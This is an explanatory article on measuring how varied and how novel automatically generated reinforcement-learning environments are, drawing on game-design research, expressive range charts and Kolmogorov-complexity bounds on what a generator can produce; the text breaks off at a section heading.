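# Measuring diversity and novelty in automatically generated training environments for agents

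## Generated training environments and the limit that game designers noticed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*: a world with rules, goals and rewards, such as a video game or a simulated warehouse. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so as to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

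R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Researchers have often trained agents in one fixed environment, such as a single Atari game. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes two problems with this. The agent may overfit, learning the quirks of its training environment and failing when a detail changes. And once its policy is good, the agent hits what Samvelyan calls a "learning wall", where it learns nothing more from practising in the same environment.

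A common remedy for both is to generate the environments automatically. A *generator* is a program or model that outputs environments from a random seed, some parameters or a prompt. The technique comes from video games, where it is called procedural content generation. In Samvelyan's MiniHack, a toolkit built on the dungeon game *NetHack*, a generator can be one short script that picks lava, water or ice, draws two rivers of it across the map, adds random monsters, turns 5% of the floor into trees and places a staircase somewhere. Each run of the script gives a different *level*, which is one concrete instance from a family of environments. Samvelyan's larger hope is for *open-endedness*, the property of a process that keeps producing things that are new and can still be learned from, so that the agent always has more to learn.

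In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave the set-up its usual mathematical form. An ordinary decision process specifies the states, actions, observations, rewards, and a transition function T(s, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s. An *underspecified* decision process adds a set Θ of free parameters, and its transition function becomes T(s, a, θ). Choosing a value of θ from Θ gives one definite level. In a maze, θ lists the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. In other settings θ can change from step to step, such as when it represents outside forces on a simulated robot.

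Training then needs a rule for choosing θ, which Dennis and colleagues write as a function Λ that maps the agent's current policy π to a probability distribution over parameter settings. The simplest choice of Λ, *domain randomization*, ignores π and draws θ uniformly at random. In *unsupervised environment design* (UED), a teacher process chooses or creates levels based on the agent's performance. The resulting sequence of levels is a *curriculum*, which ideally gets harder as the agent improves. Most developers want *zero-shot generalization*, which is good performance, without further training, on environments that were not used in training.

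### A maze with 10⁴⁷ layouts

The running example is a maze modelled on one of theirs. It has a grid of 13 by 13 cells with 50 walls, one start and one goal. The number of possible layouts is the number of ways to choose 50 of the 169 cells as walls, times 119 remaining positions for the start and 118 for the goal.

C(169, 50) × 119 × 118 = 169! / (50! × 117!) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴⁷

Treating rotations and mirror images as the same maze divides the total by at most eight. A computer that produced a billion layouts a second would need about 10³¹ years to list them all. This tiny generator is therefore effectively inexhaustible if variety is measured by the number of distinct outputs, which is the crudest measure.

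But nearly all of those layouts are just scattered blocks. A wall that runs across the grid with a single gap, the simplest recognizable structure, appears in roughly one random layout in 24,000. Layouts with two such walls, enough to divide the grid into four rooms, are far rarer. The space contains an enormous number of proper mazes, but uniform sampling almost never produces one.

Dennis and colleagues measured the effect of this on agents trained in grid mazes, where each agent could observe only the area near it. They tested the agents zero-shot on layouts that a person had designed. Agents trained by domain randomization coped with the easy tests, such as an unfamiliar number of blocks, but reached the goal in 0% of trials on the two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze. Agents trained with PAIRED, the UED method that the paper introduced, succeeded in 40% of trials on Labyrinth and 18% on Maze.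 PAIRED builds levels to maximize an estimate of *regret*, the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the return the agent gets.

Each of these percentages comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, but the gap between zero and 40% is wide. The comparison can't isolate variety as the cause, because PAIRED changed the structure of the levels and also matched their difficulty to the agent. It does show that an agent can train on levels that practically never repeat and still fail completely in a corridor.

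### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Game designers ran into a version of this problem earlier, with human players. Kate Compton, who worked on the generated planets of the 2008 game *Spore*, gave the best-known description of it. She told Motherboard that she could easily generate 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal, with each oat in a different position and orientation, and that "mathematically speaking they will all be completely unique", but that the user would probably just see a lot of oatmeal. She called perceptual uniqueness "the real metric" and said it was hard to achieve.

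The occasion was *No Man's Sky*, a 2016 space exploration game whose publicity promised 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 planets. That number is 2⁶⁴, the number of values that 64 binary digits can take. After the release, players complained that the planets soon felt alike, and Motherboard's reviewer blamed a formula with a limited number of variables, such as whether a planet is red or blue. Compton had expected this because *Spore* had made similar promises and met a similar reception. Her team had assumed that the game would succeed if the generation worked technically, then found that making the content meaningful was a separate job. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, add the example of *Borderlands 3*, which was marketed as having "over one billion guns". They treat the oatmeal problem as folk wisdom, a lesson that practitioners share because it matches their experience.

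*Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017) reports a conference talk in which Compton told designers that a small number of distinct items is better than a nonillion that players cannot tell apart, and that repeating a tree does no harm. Her rule of thumb for distinctness was to ask whether anyone would write fan fiction about the object. For *Spore*, she went through as many generated planets as she could and listed the seeds that produced good ones, which was quicker than writing a better algorithm.

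*A Generative Framework of Generativity* (Compton and Mateas, 2017), an academic account of the problem, traces it to the shape of the generator's output space. When that space is smooth and has many dimensions, a small change in the parameters produces a small change in the result, so every output has many near-duplicates. One remedy is to build structure into the space. The game *Petalz* used a clustering algorithm to divide its generated flowers into distinct groups that players could collect.

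Compton distinguished two degrees of difference between generated outputs, which *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge, 2025) takes up. Content is perceptually differentiated if a player can sense that it is not an exact copy of what came just before. It is perceptually unique if it also has a character of its own. Two random mazes side by side are easily differentiated, but hardly any random maze would be perceptually unique.

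Cardona-Rivera (2017), in *Cognitively-Grounded Procedural Content Generation*, offers a related explanation for why interest fades so quickly. He compares such generators to a kaleidoscope. Every frame is new, but after a few frames the viewer has grasped the generator's *expressive range*, roughly the spread of what it can produce, and is no longer surprised. On this account, players get bored because they have built a model of the generator that new outputs no longer change. The explanation is plausible, but his paper is a short position piece and includes no experiment to test it.

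### What differs, and for whom

*Diversity* is how much the environments in a set differ from one another, and *novelty* is how much an environment differs from earlier ones. Neither definition specifies what should differ, and people who call environments diverse may mean any of three things.

*Diversity of artefacts* is how much the levels themselves differ, such as in where the walls stand or what colour the planet is. It is the easiest kind of diversity to compute because it requires no agent.

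*Diversity of experience* concerns what happens to the agent inside the levels. If two mazes differ only in a corner that the agent never visits, its observations, actions and rewards can be identical in both. Experience also depends on the agent's policy. A better policy reaches parts of the maze that a worse one doesn't, so the same set of levels can produce more or less diverse experience as training goes on.

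*Diversity of skills* is the range of things an agent must be able to do to succeed. In layouts of scattered blocks, an agent can almost always succeed by moving and stepping around the blocks. In a labyrinth, it must follow corridors and back out of dead ends. Adding a few labyrinths to a million scattered layouts would therefore require new skills but barely change the average wall pattern.

Game designers have long known that generated content can vary without changing how the game plays. Emily Short, a writer of interactive fiction, argued in *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) that generated variety is decorative unless it is tightly bound to gameplay, and that players soon notice this and start to look past it. She thought it would be extremely hard to design a game in which ten thousand outputs required ten thousand strategies, and she did not call for that. Her example of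 a game that comes close is *Dominion*, where the same card can be useless or decisive depending on which other cards are in play. Sean Murray, who led the making of *No Man's Sky*, made a similar point when defending the game to Motherboard. He said that players got excited about finding a new technology and that the shape of a tree did not matter much.

Levels that look alike can also require different actions, and this matters more for training. In one MiniHack task, the agent must cross a river of lava using a single item, which may be a potion, ring or pair of boots that lets it levitate, or a frost horn or wand of cold. Levels with different items can look nearly the same, but a policy that has learned only to drink the potion cannot cross when the item is a wand.

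### Running dry

*Saturation* is the point after which more generated environments add nothing by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a generator can reach saturation by one measure while still far from it by another.

*Perceived saturation* is the oatmeal problem: people stop noticing anything new. Finding it takes human judgements, from players or from a panel of raters.

*Measured saturation* occurs when new levels stop producing new values of a chosen statistic, and the choice of statistic can determine the result in advance. In the 13 by 13 maze, the number of walls saturates at the first level because it is always 50. The distance from start to goal, counted in steps as if there were no walls, can take only 24 values, and some tens of thousands of random levels will almost certainly include all of them. The exact layout has so many possible values that it will not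 saturate in the lifetime of the universe.

*Saturation in the trained agent* means that training on more levels no longer improves the agent's performance, especially on levels held back for testing. This can happen because the agent has mastered everything the generator offers, or because the remaining levels are too hard or impossible, so the agent fails them all and learns nothing. Telling these cases apart requires some estimate of a level's *learnability*, which is how much the agent can gain from training on it.

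The evidence so far suggests that easily computed statistics are poor substitutes for human judgement. Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All the Same* that designers who use similarity metrics often do not know whether players perceive the same similarities. According to Hervé and colleagues, studies that compared common metrics with players' experience found only a few correlations, all weak. In one of their examples, researchers computed the entropy of block positions in *Minecraft* maps before and after an algorithm had built a settlement. The untouched landscape largely determined the entropy value, although the players' experience depended mostly on the few new houses.

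There is even less reason to expect a player's boredom to coincide with an agent's lack of progress. Levels that bore a player within an hour can keep improving an agent for weeks. People recognize a recoloured planet at once because they have seen things in different colours all their lives. An untrained network has no such experience, and a long run of dull recolourings may stop it from tying its behaviour to one colour. Dennis and colleagues criticize domain randomization but grant that it has had practical successes, citing OpenAI's work on a robot hand.

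An environment can also seem novel to a person without being useful for training an agent. Hervé and colleagues note that the generated bases in *No Man's Sky* may be inhabited, abandoned or overrun by aliens, and each state suggests a different story to a player. If the same actions earned the same rewards in all three, an agent that had mastered one and could ignore the scenery would gain nothing from the others. A maze with its goal walled in might seem clever and surprising to a person, but no policy could reach the goal.

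The designers' experience can't be treated as a finding about agents, but the mechanism that Cardona-Rivera proposed may still apply to them. In that mechanism, a learner works out the rule behind a generator, and later outputs stop mattering. A player who has worked out the rule would get bored and say so, whereas an agent that has learned it would score well on every new level from the same generator. The agent's training curve would therefore look best when additional levels had stopped improving it.

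## Charting the range of a generator's output

A developer can check how much a generator's levels vary before training any agent on them. Ten thousand levels are too many to inspect one by one, and a few impressive examples may reflect careful selection more than the generator's usual output. *Expressive range analysis*, introduced by Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010), reduces each level to two numbers and plots thousands of levels on one chart. Developers at the time tended to report how many levels a generator could make and how fast, but those figures don't measure whether the levels differ.

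### The procedure

The method has four steps.

1. Choose measurements that a program can compute for a whole level. They should be *emergent*, meaning that they result from the generator's rules and nobody sets them directly.
2. Run the generator many times and compute the measurements for every level.
3. Draw a two-dimensional histogram. Each axis is one measurement, a grid divides the plane into bins, and the colour of a bin gives the number of levels in it. Peaks mark what the generator makes most often, and holes mark what it seldom or never makes.
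4. Change one of the generator's settings, draw the chart again and compare.

A textbook chapter by Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, *Evaluating content generators* (2016), adds advice on the first two steps. It recommends choosing measurements that are as far as possible from the generator's input parameters. If a generator has a difficulty setting and the chart's axis is also difficulty, the chart can only confirm that the setting works. The chapter also recommends drawing larger and larger samples until the chart stops changing. This is enough to locate the peaks, but a bin that is empty after 10,000 levels may no longer be empty after a million.

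Another approach is to measure variety from the generator's code. *ProcFunc* (2026), which presents a Python system for generating three-dimensional content, calculates the entropy of the choices its generators make. Its basic material generators average 81.3 bits, and the figure rises to 134 bits when generators can be combined. According to the paper, such figures are meaningful only if every parameter produces a useful visual change. The 13 by 13 maze from the previous section illustrates the problem, because a uniform choice among its layouts has an entropy of about 158 bits, but nearly all of them are scattered blocks.

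### Ten thousand levels from Launchpad

Smith and Whitehead applied the method to Launchpad, their level generator for two-dimensional platform games such as *Super Mario World*, in which the player runs and jumps through a course of obstacles. Launchpad first creates a rhythm of player actions, such as three short hops, and then replaces each action with a piece of scenery that requires it. A model of the player's movement ensures that every level is playable.

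Their first measurement, *linearity*, describes a level's profile. It takes the midpoint of each of the level's n platforms, fits a straight line to these points by linear regression, and averages the distances from the line:

linearity = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the height of platform i and ŷᵢ is the height of the line at the same place. Smith and Whitehead rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The measure's name is misleading, because 0 means highly linear and 1 means highly non-linear. A steady staircase scores 0, as does flat ground.

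The second measurement, *leniency*, approximates how forgiving a level is. Each element has a fixed score:

| Element | Score |
|---|---|
| Gap, enemy or fall | +1.0 |
| Spring or stomper (a crushing obstacle) | +0.5 |
| Moving platform | −0.5 |
| Jump with no gap | −1.0 |

The level's leniency is the sum of these scores. The published values lie between −1 and 1, as they would if the sum were divided by the number of elements. Despite the name, a higher score means a less lenient level. Smith and Whitehead chose the scores by intuition and hesitated to call the result a measure of difficulty, which also depends on the order of the elements.

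Launchpad's developers generated 10,000 levels with every type of scenery equally weighted and every rhythm allowed. The chart leaned slightly toward harsh levels, probably because more of the element types are harmful than harmless. It leaned clearly toward linear levels, which surprised them. They traced this to a late change in development. Their early levels had lacked the locally repeated patterns of the Mario games, so they had made each element slightly more likely to appear again once Launchpad had chosen it. One upward jump therefore tended to follow another, and a series of similar steps lies close to a straight line. They wrote that they would never have realized how much this change affected the levels without the analysis.

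They did not report a run with the rule switched off, which would have tested the explanation directly, but the fourth step gave it some support. Denser and longer rhythms contain more actions, so the rule has more chances to apply, and both gave more linear levels. Regular rhythms gave the widest spread, with no sharp peak. Swing rhythms, which alternate short and long beats, and random rhythms narrowed the range, perhaps because they leave too little time for slow elements such as springs. Favouring one type of scenery shifted leniency drastically, but this is nearly true by definition, since each type has its own leniency score.

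Launchpad also has filters, called critics, that select levels matching a designer's wishes. Only about 100 of the 10,000 levels scored well on each critic. The levels that best fitted a straight control line were highly linear, as expected, while those with the requested mix of elements still covered a good range on both axes. A developer who filters levels before training should therefore chart the levels that remain, because those are the ones the agent receives.

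### Three maze generators on one chart

Two natural measurements for the maze are the number of steps in the shortest route from start to goal and the number of dead ends, meaning open cells with exactly one open neighbour. The uniform generator from the previous section does not directly control either.

Two standard algorithms make proper corridors. Depth-first search carves a passage until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks, which produces long corridors. Randomized Prim's algorithm grows the maze from many places at once, which produces many short branches. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark of how language models navigate, uses a mix of the two. Both kinds of maze are trees, so exactly one route connects any two cells. On a 13 by 13 grid they have 72 walls instead of 50.

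The counts below are invented for illustration, though they are realistic for 10,000 levels from each generator.

| Shortest route | Dead ends | Uniform random | Depth-first | Prim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 steps | 0–10 | 1,050 | 2,200 | 0 |
| 1–10 steps | over 10 | 4,470 | 0 | 3,400 |
| 11–20 steps | 0–10 | 650 | 2,300 | 0 |
| 11–20 steps | over 10 | 2,760 | 0 | 4,900 |
| 21–30 steps | 0–10 | 30 | 2,000 | 0 |
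| 21–30 steps | over 10 | 130 | 0 | 1,600 |
| over 30 steps | 0–10 | 0 | 3,500 | 0 |
| over 30 steps | over 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| no route | any | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Most routes in the uniform generator's levels are short and almost none exceed 20 steps, so an agent trained on them would hardly ever practise a long route. In 900 levels, the goal cannot be reached. These levels have no route length, so they need a separate row to appear in the chart. Adding depth-first mazes to the training set would supply the missing long routes.

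The dead-end count is more troublesome. A uniform layout of scattered blocks has 13.1 dead ends on average, by direct calculation, which is more than a typical depth-first maze has. Most are nooks one cell deep between neighbouring blocks, but each counts the same as a long blind corridor. As a result, most of the solvable uniform levels share bins with Prim mazes, which are very different to walk through.

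A better measurement would account for depth. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study that tests language models on mazes, describes a procedure called dead-end filling. The procedure walls up every dead end except the start and goal. This may create new dead ends, so it repeats until none are left. In a tree maze, only the route from start to goal remains. In a scattered layout, the filling stops early because most open cells lie on loops. The number of filled cells would therefore separate the uniform levels from the Prim mazes. *Lost in Aggregation* controls difficulty with a similar quantity, the total length of the false branches divided by the length of the solution.

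Whether a measurement is emergent depends on the generator. *Beyond Specialization* (2026), which trains navigation agents on generated maps, uses a Prim maze generator with a setting that removes a fraction of the walls, creating loops and reducing dead ends. A chart of dead ends would largely confirm that the setting works, while a chart of route lengths could reveal something unexpected. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) includes written instructions for generating mazes, in which a path of more than ten steps counts as hard and one of fewer than five as easy. When a prompt specifies path lengths, their spread is mainly evidence of how well the generator follows instructions.

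The sample is also harder to define for a prompted model. Boucher, Smith and Telliel point out in *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems* (2024) that a conventional generator usually starts from random numbers, whereas a language model needs words. Random prompts would mostly yield irrelevant output, so someone has to choose the prompts. The resulting chart describes the model and those prompts together, and either may cause a narrow range.

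### Choosing the pair

The choice of measurements is the method's main weakness. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) found limited consensus on how to evaluate new level generators. *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) observed that researchers often reuse linearity and leniency without justifying the choice. Sometimes they keep the names but measure something different. One dungeon generator's "linearity" was based on the number of paths between doors, and another team's "leniency" was the number of rewards minus the number of enemies. A chart can also show a wide spread on two measurements while every level has the same value on a third.

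One response is to chart every pair of measurements. In *Expanding Expressive Range* (2018), Adam Summerville warned that ad hoc evaluation invites cherry-picking and introduced corner plots to counter it. A corner plot arranges many charts in a triangle, with each measurement's own distribution on the diagonal and the pairs off it. This prevents a researcher from showing only the flattering pair, but with 18 measurements a reader already has 153 pairs to examine.

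Withington and Tokarchuk instead tried to rank the pairs using three criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

- *Fitness independence* is high when good levels occur all over the chart. They divided the chart into 20 by 20 bins, averaged the playability of the levels in each bin, and then averaged over the grid.
- *Mutual correlation* is scored 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two measurements. If one measurement predicts the other, much of the chart is out of reach and the second axis adds little.
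- *Alternative metric correlation* indicates how well the pair stands in for the measurements left out. For each omitted measurement they took its stronger correlation with either member of the pair, ignoring the sign, and averaged the results.

They tested these on 9,015 Mario levels, 15 from the original game and the rest from nine generators. Half of the 18 measurements came from the level's structure and half from a run in which a program played the level using A*, a standard path-search algorithm. The pair with the best average rank was density (the number of places where Mario can stand, divided by the level's length) and Mario's average height during the run. The worst pair was the number of solid tiles and how often solid tiles touch, which are nearly the same thing.

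No pair of metrics could represent all the others. The best pair scored 0.985 for mutual correlation but only 0.551 for alternative metric correlation, and no pair scored above 0.610 on that criterion. The criteria also conflicted. Empty space paired with the longest jump ranked first of 153 for mutual correlation and last for fitness independence, because one level was so crowded with enemies that the program bounced along on top of them and stayed airborne for 148 frames. No other level exceeded 62 frames, so the outlier stretched the axis and squeezed the other levels into a few bins.

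Pairs that combined a structural measurement with one from the program's playthrough did well, filling 15 of the 20 places in the top-five lists. Some pairs appear more than once, but mixed pairs still make up 12 of the 17 distinct ones (71%), compared with 53% of all possible pairs. This is weak evidence because it comes from one game and one set of measurements. A plausible explanation is that the actions needed to cross a level provide a different kind of information from the arrangement of its tiles. For training environments, this is a reason to use a playthrough measurement on at least one axis.

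### Players' judgements

None of the three criteria uses players' judgments. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015) had 37 people each play one level from each of four generators and rate how difficult it was, how good it looked and how much they enjoyed it. Leniency correlated with rated difficulty at only 0.199, and linearity with rated looks at 0.18. None of the measurements correlated with enjoyment.

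Two of the generators built levels from similar pieces but arranged them differently. In one, difficulty rose to a peak and then fell, while in the other it varied at random. The two scored almost identically on all four measurements, but players enjoyed the first significantly more. A measurement that adds up a level's elements discards their order, so it could not have detected this difference.

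Mariño and colleagues had deliberately tuned the generators to similar difficulty, which left less variation for leniency to predict and may partly explain the low correlation. In *Understanding Mario*, Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017) found stronger correlations across 1,437 much shorter levels. Leniency correlated with rated difficulty at 0.53, and a plain count of enemies reached 0.72. Two people who rated the same levels agreed at 0.80, so the enemy count came close to the best one could expect. But all the levels came from one generator, which may vary difficulty mainly by adding enemies. The same count could predict difficulty poorly for levels that are hard because of their gaps.

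A metric that is useful in one game can be almost useless in another. In *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, Hervé and Salge (2021) adapted several metrics to *Minecraft* settlements. They calculated how much information each gave about which of ten generators built a settlement, where perfect identification would take 3.32 bits. Linearity gave about 0.1 bits and density 0.04. The proportion of useful blocks, such as beds and chests, was a much better guide to quality, with a correlation of 0.84 with the judges' overall scores. With only ten generators and about 70 correlations tested, some of the apparent successes may be due to chance.

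### Searching for the missing levels

A region of the chart may be empty because the generator misses levels that exist, or because no level can have that combination of properties, such as a maze with a route of 150 steps and only 119 open cells. If the missing levels are possible but very rare, more sampling can't settle which explanation is right.

*Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020) describes a dungeon design tool that uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good levels in each bin of a grid of measurements. In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) instead gave the bin's values to a constraint solver as requirements. They started from 2,302 short segments of *Super Mario Bros.* and charted density (the number of non-background tiles) against difficulty (the number of enemy and hazard tiles). Their program repeatedly picked one of the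 emptiest bins and asked the solver for a level with exactly those counts. It stopped trying a bin once the bin held ten levels or an attempt failed.

The solver also had to copy local tile patterns from the original game, and the strictness of this rule made a large difference. In 12 hours, the solver produced 177 levels in 200 attempts with the strictest of three patterns and 313 in 315 with the loosest. Successful attempts averaged 150 seconds with the strictest pattern and about one second with the loosest. For each pattern, the solver found no solution in two attempts. Another 21 attempts with the strictest pattern ran out of time, so it is unknown whether those levels exist. The loosest pattern allowed more uncommon structures, such as pipes at odd heights. When the same solver generated levels at random, without target counts, it covered quite different parts of the chart.

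Bazzaz and Cooper suggest using the approach to build more diverse datasets for training generative models, and it could also supply levels to an agent. However, when a search deliberately fills every bin, density and difficulty are no longer emergent properties, and a full chart shows only that the search worked. Checking the result would require measurements the search did not use. The approach also favours properties the solver can count. Bazzaz and Cooper left linearity for future work because it is harder to express as a constraint.

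In *Metrics for Exploration Games*, a draft from August 2026, Mawhorter and Mawhorter call the existing metrics for such games very rudimentary and propose new ways of representing a game's space, from which richer metrics can be derived. One example is a "cyclic percentage". Loops matter in mazes too, because an agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze without loops has to retrace its path to that turn.

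### What the agent would have to learn

A chart lets someone training an agent find gaps and uneven sampling with little effort, before using any computing power on training. It can also expose a hidden bias like Launchpad's. An agent trained on Launchpad's levels could learn to expect a second upward jump after the first, a habit that might fail in another game.

Two levels in the same bin may require different skills. A uniform layout and a Prim maze can both have a 15-step route and 14 dead ends, but only the maze requires the agent to follow corridors and back out of them. Uniform layouts with routes of 5 and 20 steps are far apart on the chart, but the agent can usually solve both by stepping around the blocks.

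A skill can also be missing from every level on the chart. Launchpad never lets the player choose between paths or turn around, so an agent could master all 10,000 levels without ever having to backtrack. Smith and Whitehead knew about this limit from the algorithm. The levels' linearity and leniency scores would not have revealed it, however widely they were spread.

Measurements from a playthrough come closer to what an agent has to do, but they depend on the player. A shortest-path program has the full map of a maze and reaches the goal without entering any dead ends, whereas an agent that sees only the cells around it may enter several.

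## Estimating when a generator stops producing anything new

A chart of 10,000 generated levels doesn't show whether the next 10,000 will add anything new. A developer can estimate how much is left in two ways. The first uses the generator's code to set an upper bound on how complex its levels can be, which helps explain why a huge output can be dull. The second gives the developer a usable number by counting the kinds of level that appear only once in a sample.

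### A limit from the generator's code

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, including any input the program needs. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a two-line loop prints it. The record of a thousand coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program for it is much shorter than the record. The value depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant that is the same for all objects (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

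Rabii and Cook use this measure to relate three properties of a generator G: the length of its code |G|, the number N of different levels it can output, and the complexity K* of the most complex one. They call a generator ideal if it always finishes, takes an input of fixed length and never gives the same output for two inputs. With an input of n bits, an ideal generator has exactly 2ⁿ outputs, so log₂ N = n. Their theorem is:

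log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ log₂ N + |G|

The generator G produces each output from some n-bit input, so G and that input together specify the output in |G| + n bits. This gives the upper bound, since the shortest specification of any output, including the most complex one, can be at most this long.

The lower bound comes from counting descriptions. Two outputs cannot share a description, because a program with a given input has only one result. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits. There are 2ⁿ outputs, so at least one needs a description of n bits or more.

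In Rabii and Cook's slides, |G| is the length of the code in its most compressed form, so comments and unused functions do not count. Real generators often produce the same level from different seeds, but the proof still works if the upper bound uses the length of the seed and the lower bound uses the number of distinct levels.

A generator with 8,000 bits of code (1,000 bytes) and a 32-bit seed can produce 4,294,967,296 levels. The most complex of them has a complexity between 32 and 8,032 bits, however large the levels are. Even if each level is a map of a million tiles, anyone who has the generator can specify one with 32 bits. Such levels can still look entirely random. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) describes programs that expand a seed of about 1,000 bits into 10 billion bits that are practically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

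If this generator made the 13 by 13 mazes of the earlier sections, it could produce at most one in every 8 × 10³⁷ possible layouts. With seeds drawn at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 levels, long before the generator runs out of new ones. This is an instance of the birthday problem. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) uses the same reasoning to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. If samples of s images often contain a duplicate, the number is probably about s². This estimate can be far too low when one image is very common, because an image with a 10% chance of appearing in each draw will probably appear at least twice in 20 draws, even if the generator can produce billions of others.

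Rabii and Cook give the example of a generator of flower pictures for the game *Tea Garden*. Changing one number in its code shrank the flowers from 12 by 12 pixels to 6 by 6, which reduced the number of possible flowers but left the code the same length. With four colours per pixel, for example, there are at most 2²⁸⁸ large pictures and 2⁷² small ones. Rabii and Cook conclude that the most complex flower also became simpler. They are almost certainly right, but the theorem alone does not guarantee it. If the code took 8,000 bits and every picture were reachable, the theorem would place the complexity of the most complex large flower between 288 and 8,288 bits and that of the most complex small one between 72 and 8,072, and these ranges overlap. A better reason is that a very short program can print any small flower from a list of its 36 colours, which takes 72 bits in this example.

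### How much of saturation the theorem explains

Under the theorem's upper bound, a developer can get much more complex levels only by writing more code or allowing more outputs. Code that captures design knowledge takes a lot of work to write. *Minecraft*'s developers kept its 64-bit seed when they added villages, so Rabii and Cook expect that the extra complexity required more code. Combining parts at random takes little work, but each bit of complexity gained this way doubles the number of outputs, with no new code to shape them, which is why they titled their paper *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*. The arithmetic is sound, but the theorem does not cover perception, so the claim that the extra outputs will look alike is a judgement from experience.

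It also concerns the most complex level, while a developer usually cares about the typical one. This difference matters less for ideal generators, because fewer than one output in 2ᶜ can have a complexity more than c bits below log₂ N, by a counting argument that Finzi and colleagues give for random strings. In the 32-bit example, fewer than one level in 1,000 falls below 22 bits. This guarantee doesn't apply to a generator that returns the same empty room for half its seeds.

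A more serious problem is that this measure rates random noise as more complex than a proper maze. Given a program for the maze format, a typical layout of scattered blocks takes about 158 bits to specify. A maze of the kind that depth-first search carves takes only about 77, roughly half as many, because the rules for corridors exclude most arrangements of walls.

Finzi and colleagues showed experimentally that the length of a generator's code is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output. They used cellular automata made of rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify the rule, so generators that differ only in their rule have practically the same length. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, the models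 soon predicted perfectly and had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looks random to a predictor with limited computing power. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued.

An agent can also learn a great deal from a short program. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are simple to describe, but the resulting network holds megabytes of information. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run, so it doesn't count knowledge that takes thousands of hours of computing to work out. The 8,032-bit limit therefore doesn't cap what an agent could learn from the example generator.

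No one can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that researchers have to use substitutes, such as a file's size after gzip compression. For a large pseudorandom level, the compressed file would be nearly as long as the original, far above the level's true Kolmogorov complexity.

The theorem supports part of Cardona-Rivera's kaleidoscope account, in which interest fades once the viewer has grasped the generator's range. A learner that had fully learned the 8,000-bit generator would find at most 32 new bits in each further level, all from the seed. The theorem does not cover how long that learning would take, which for an agent may be most of the training run.

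### Generators with memory

In some training methods, the generator stores past levels and uses the agent's current state to choose the next one. The generator's input then has no fixed length, so the theorem does not apply as it stands. Rabii and Cook do not treat this case. The extension below is an inference from a result in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016).

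Their result covers any deterministic system that a computer can simulate. The complexity of the system's state at step t is at most the sum of the complexities of its rule, its starting state and the number t, plus a constant. The generator, its archive of levels and the learning agent together count as one such system if all their random numbers come from a stored seed. Specifying a step number near a million takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. After a million steps, the archive and the agent's weights might fill a disk, but their joint complexity would have grown by only a few dozen bits.

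New input to the generator raises this limit by at most the length of that input. A new 32-bit random number for each level would add up to 32 million bits over a million levels, but nearly all of them would be noise. Levels or tasks written by people could also add structure.

Memory removes the cap of 2³² outputs only if the format of the levels can grow. The 13 by 13 maze has a fixed set of layouts, no matter which process chooses them. POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses for simulated walkers, had a similar limit in its terrain encoding.

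Kolmogorov complexity is too crude a measure to settle whether a generator with memory can avoid saturation. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues point out that a program that merely lists all strings in order counts as open-ended by this measure, since the complexity of its outputs keeps reaching new highs. A developer therefore has to examine what the generator produces.

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) measured novelty in a system that repeatedly rewrites earlier command-line tasks into new ones. After 15 rounds, the tasks had become somewhat more similar but had not become copies of one another. Median novelty scores relative to the parent task were 0.36 for the instructions, 0.33 for the program that checks the answer, and 0.18 for the solution. Descendants of 218 of the 363 original tasks present in the first round were still in the pool. These figures are encouraging,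 but comparing a task only with its parent would miss a resemblance to one from ten rounds earlier.

### Counting what appears only once

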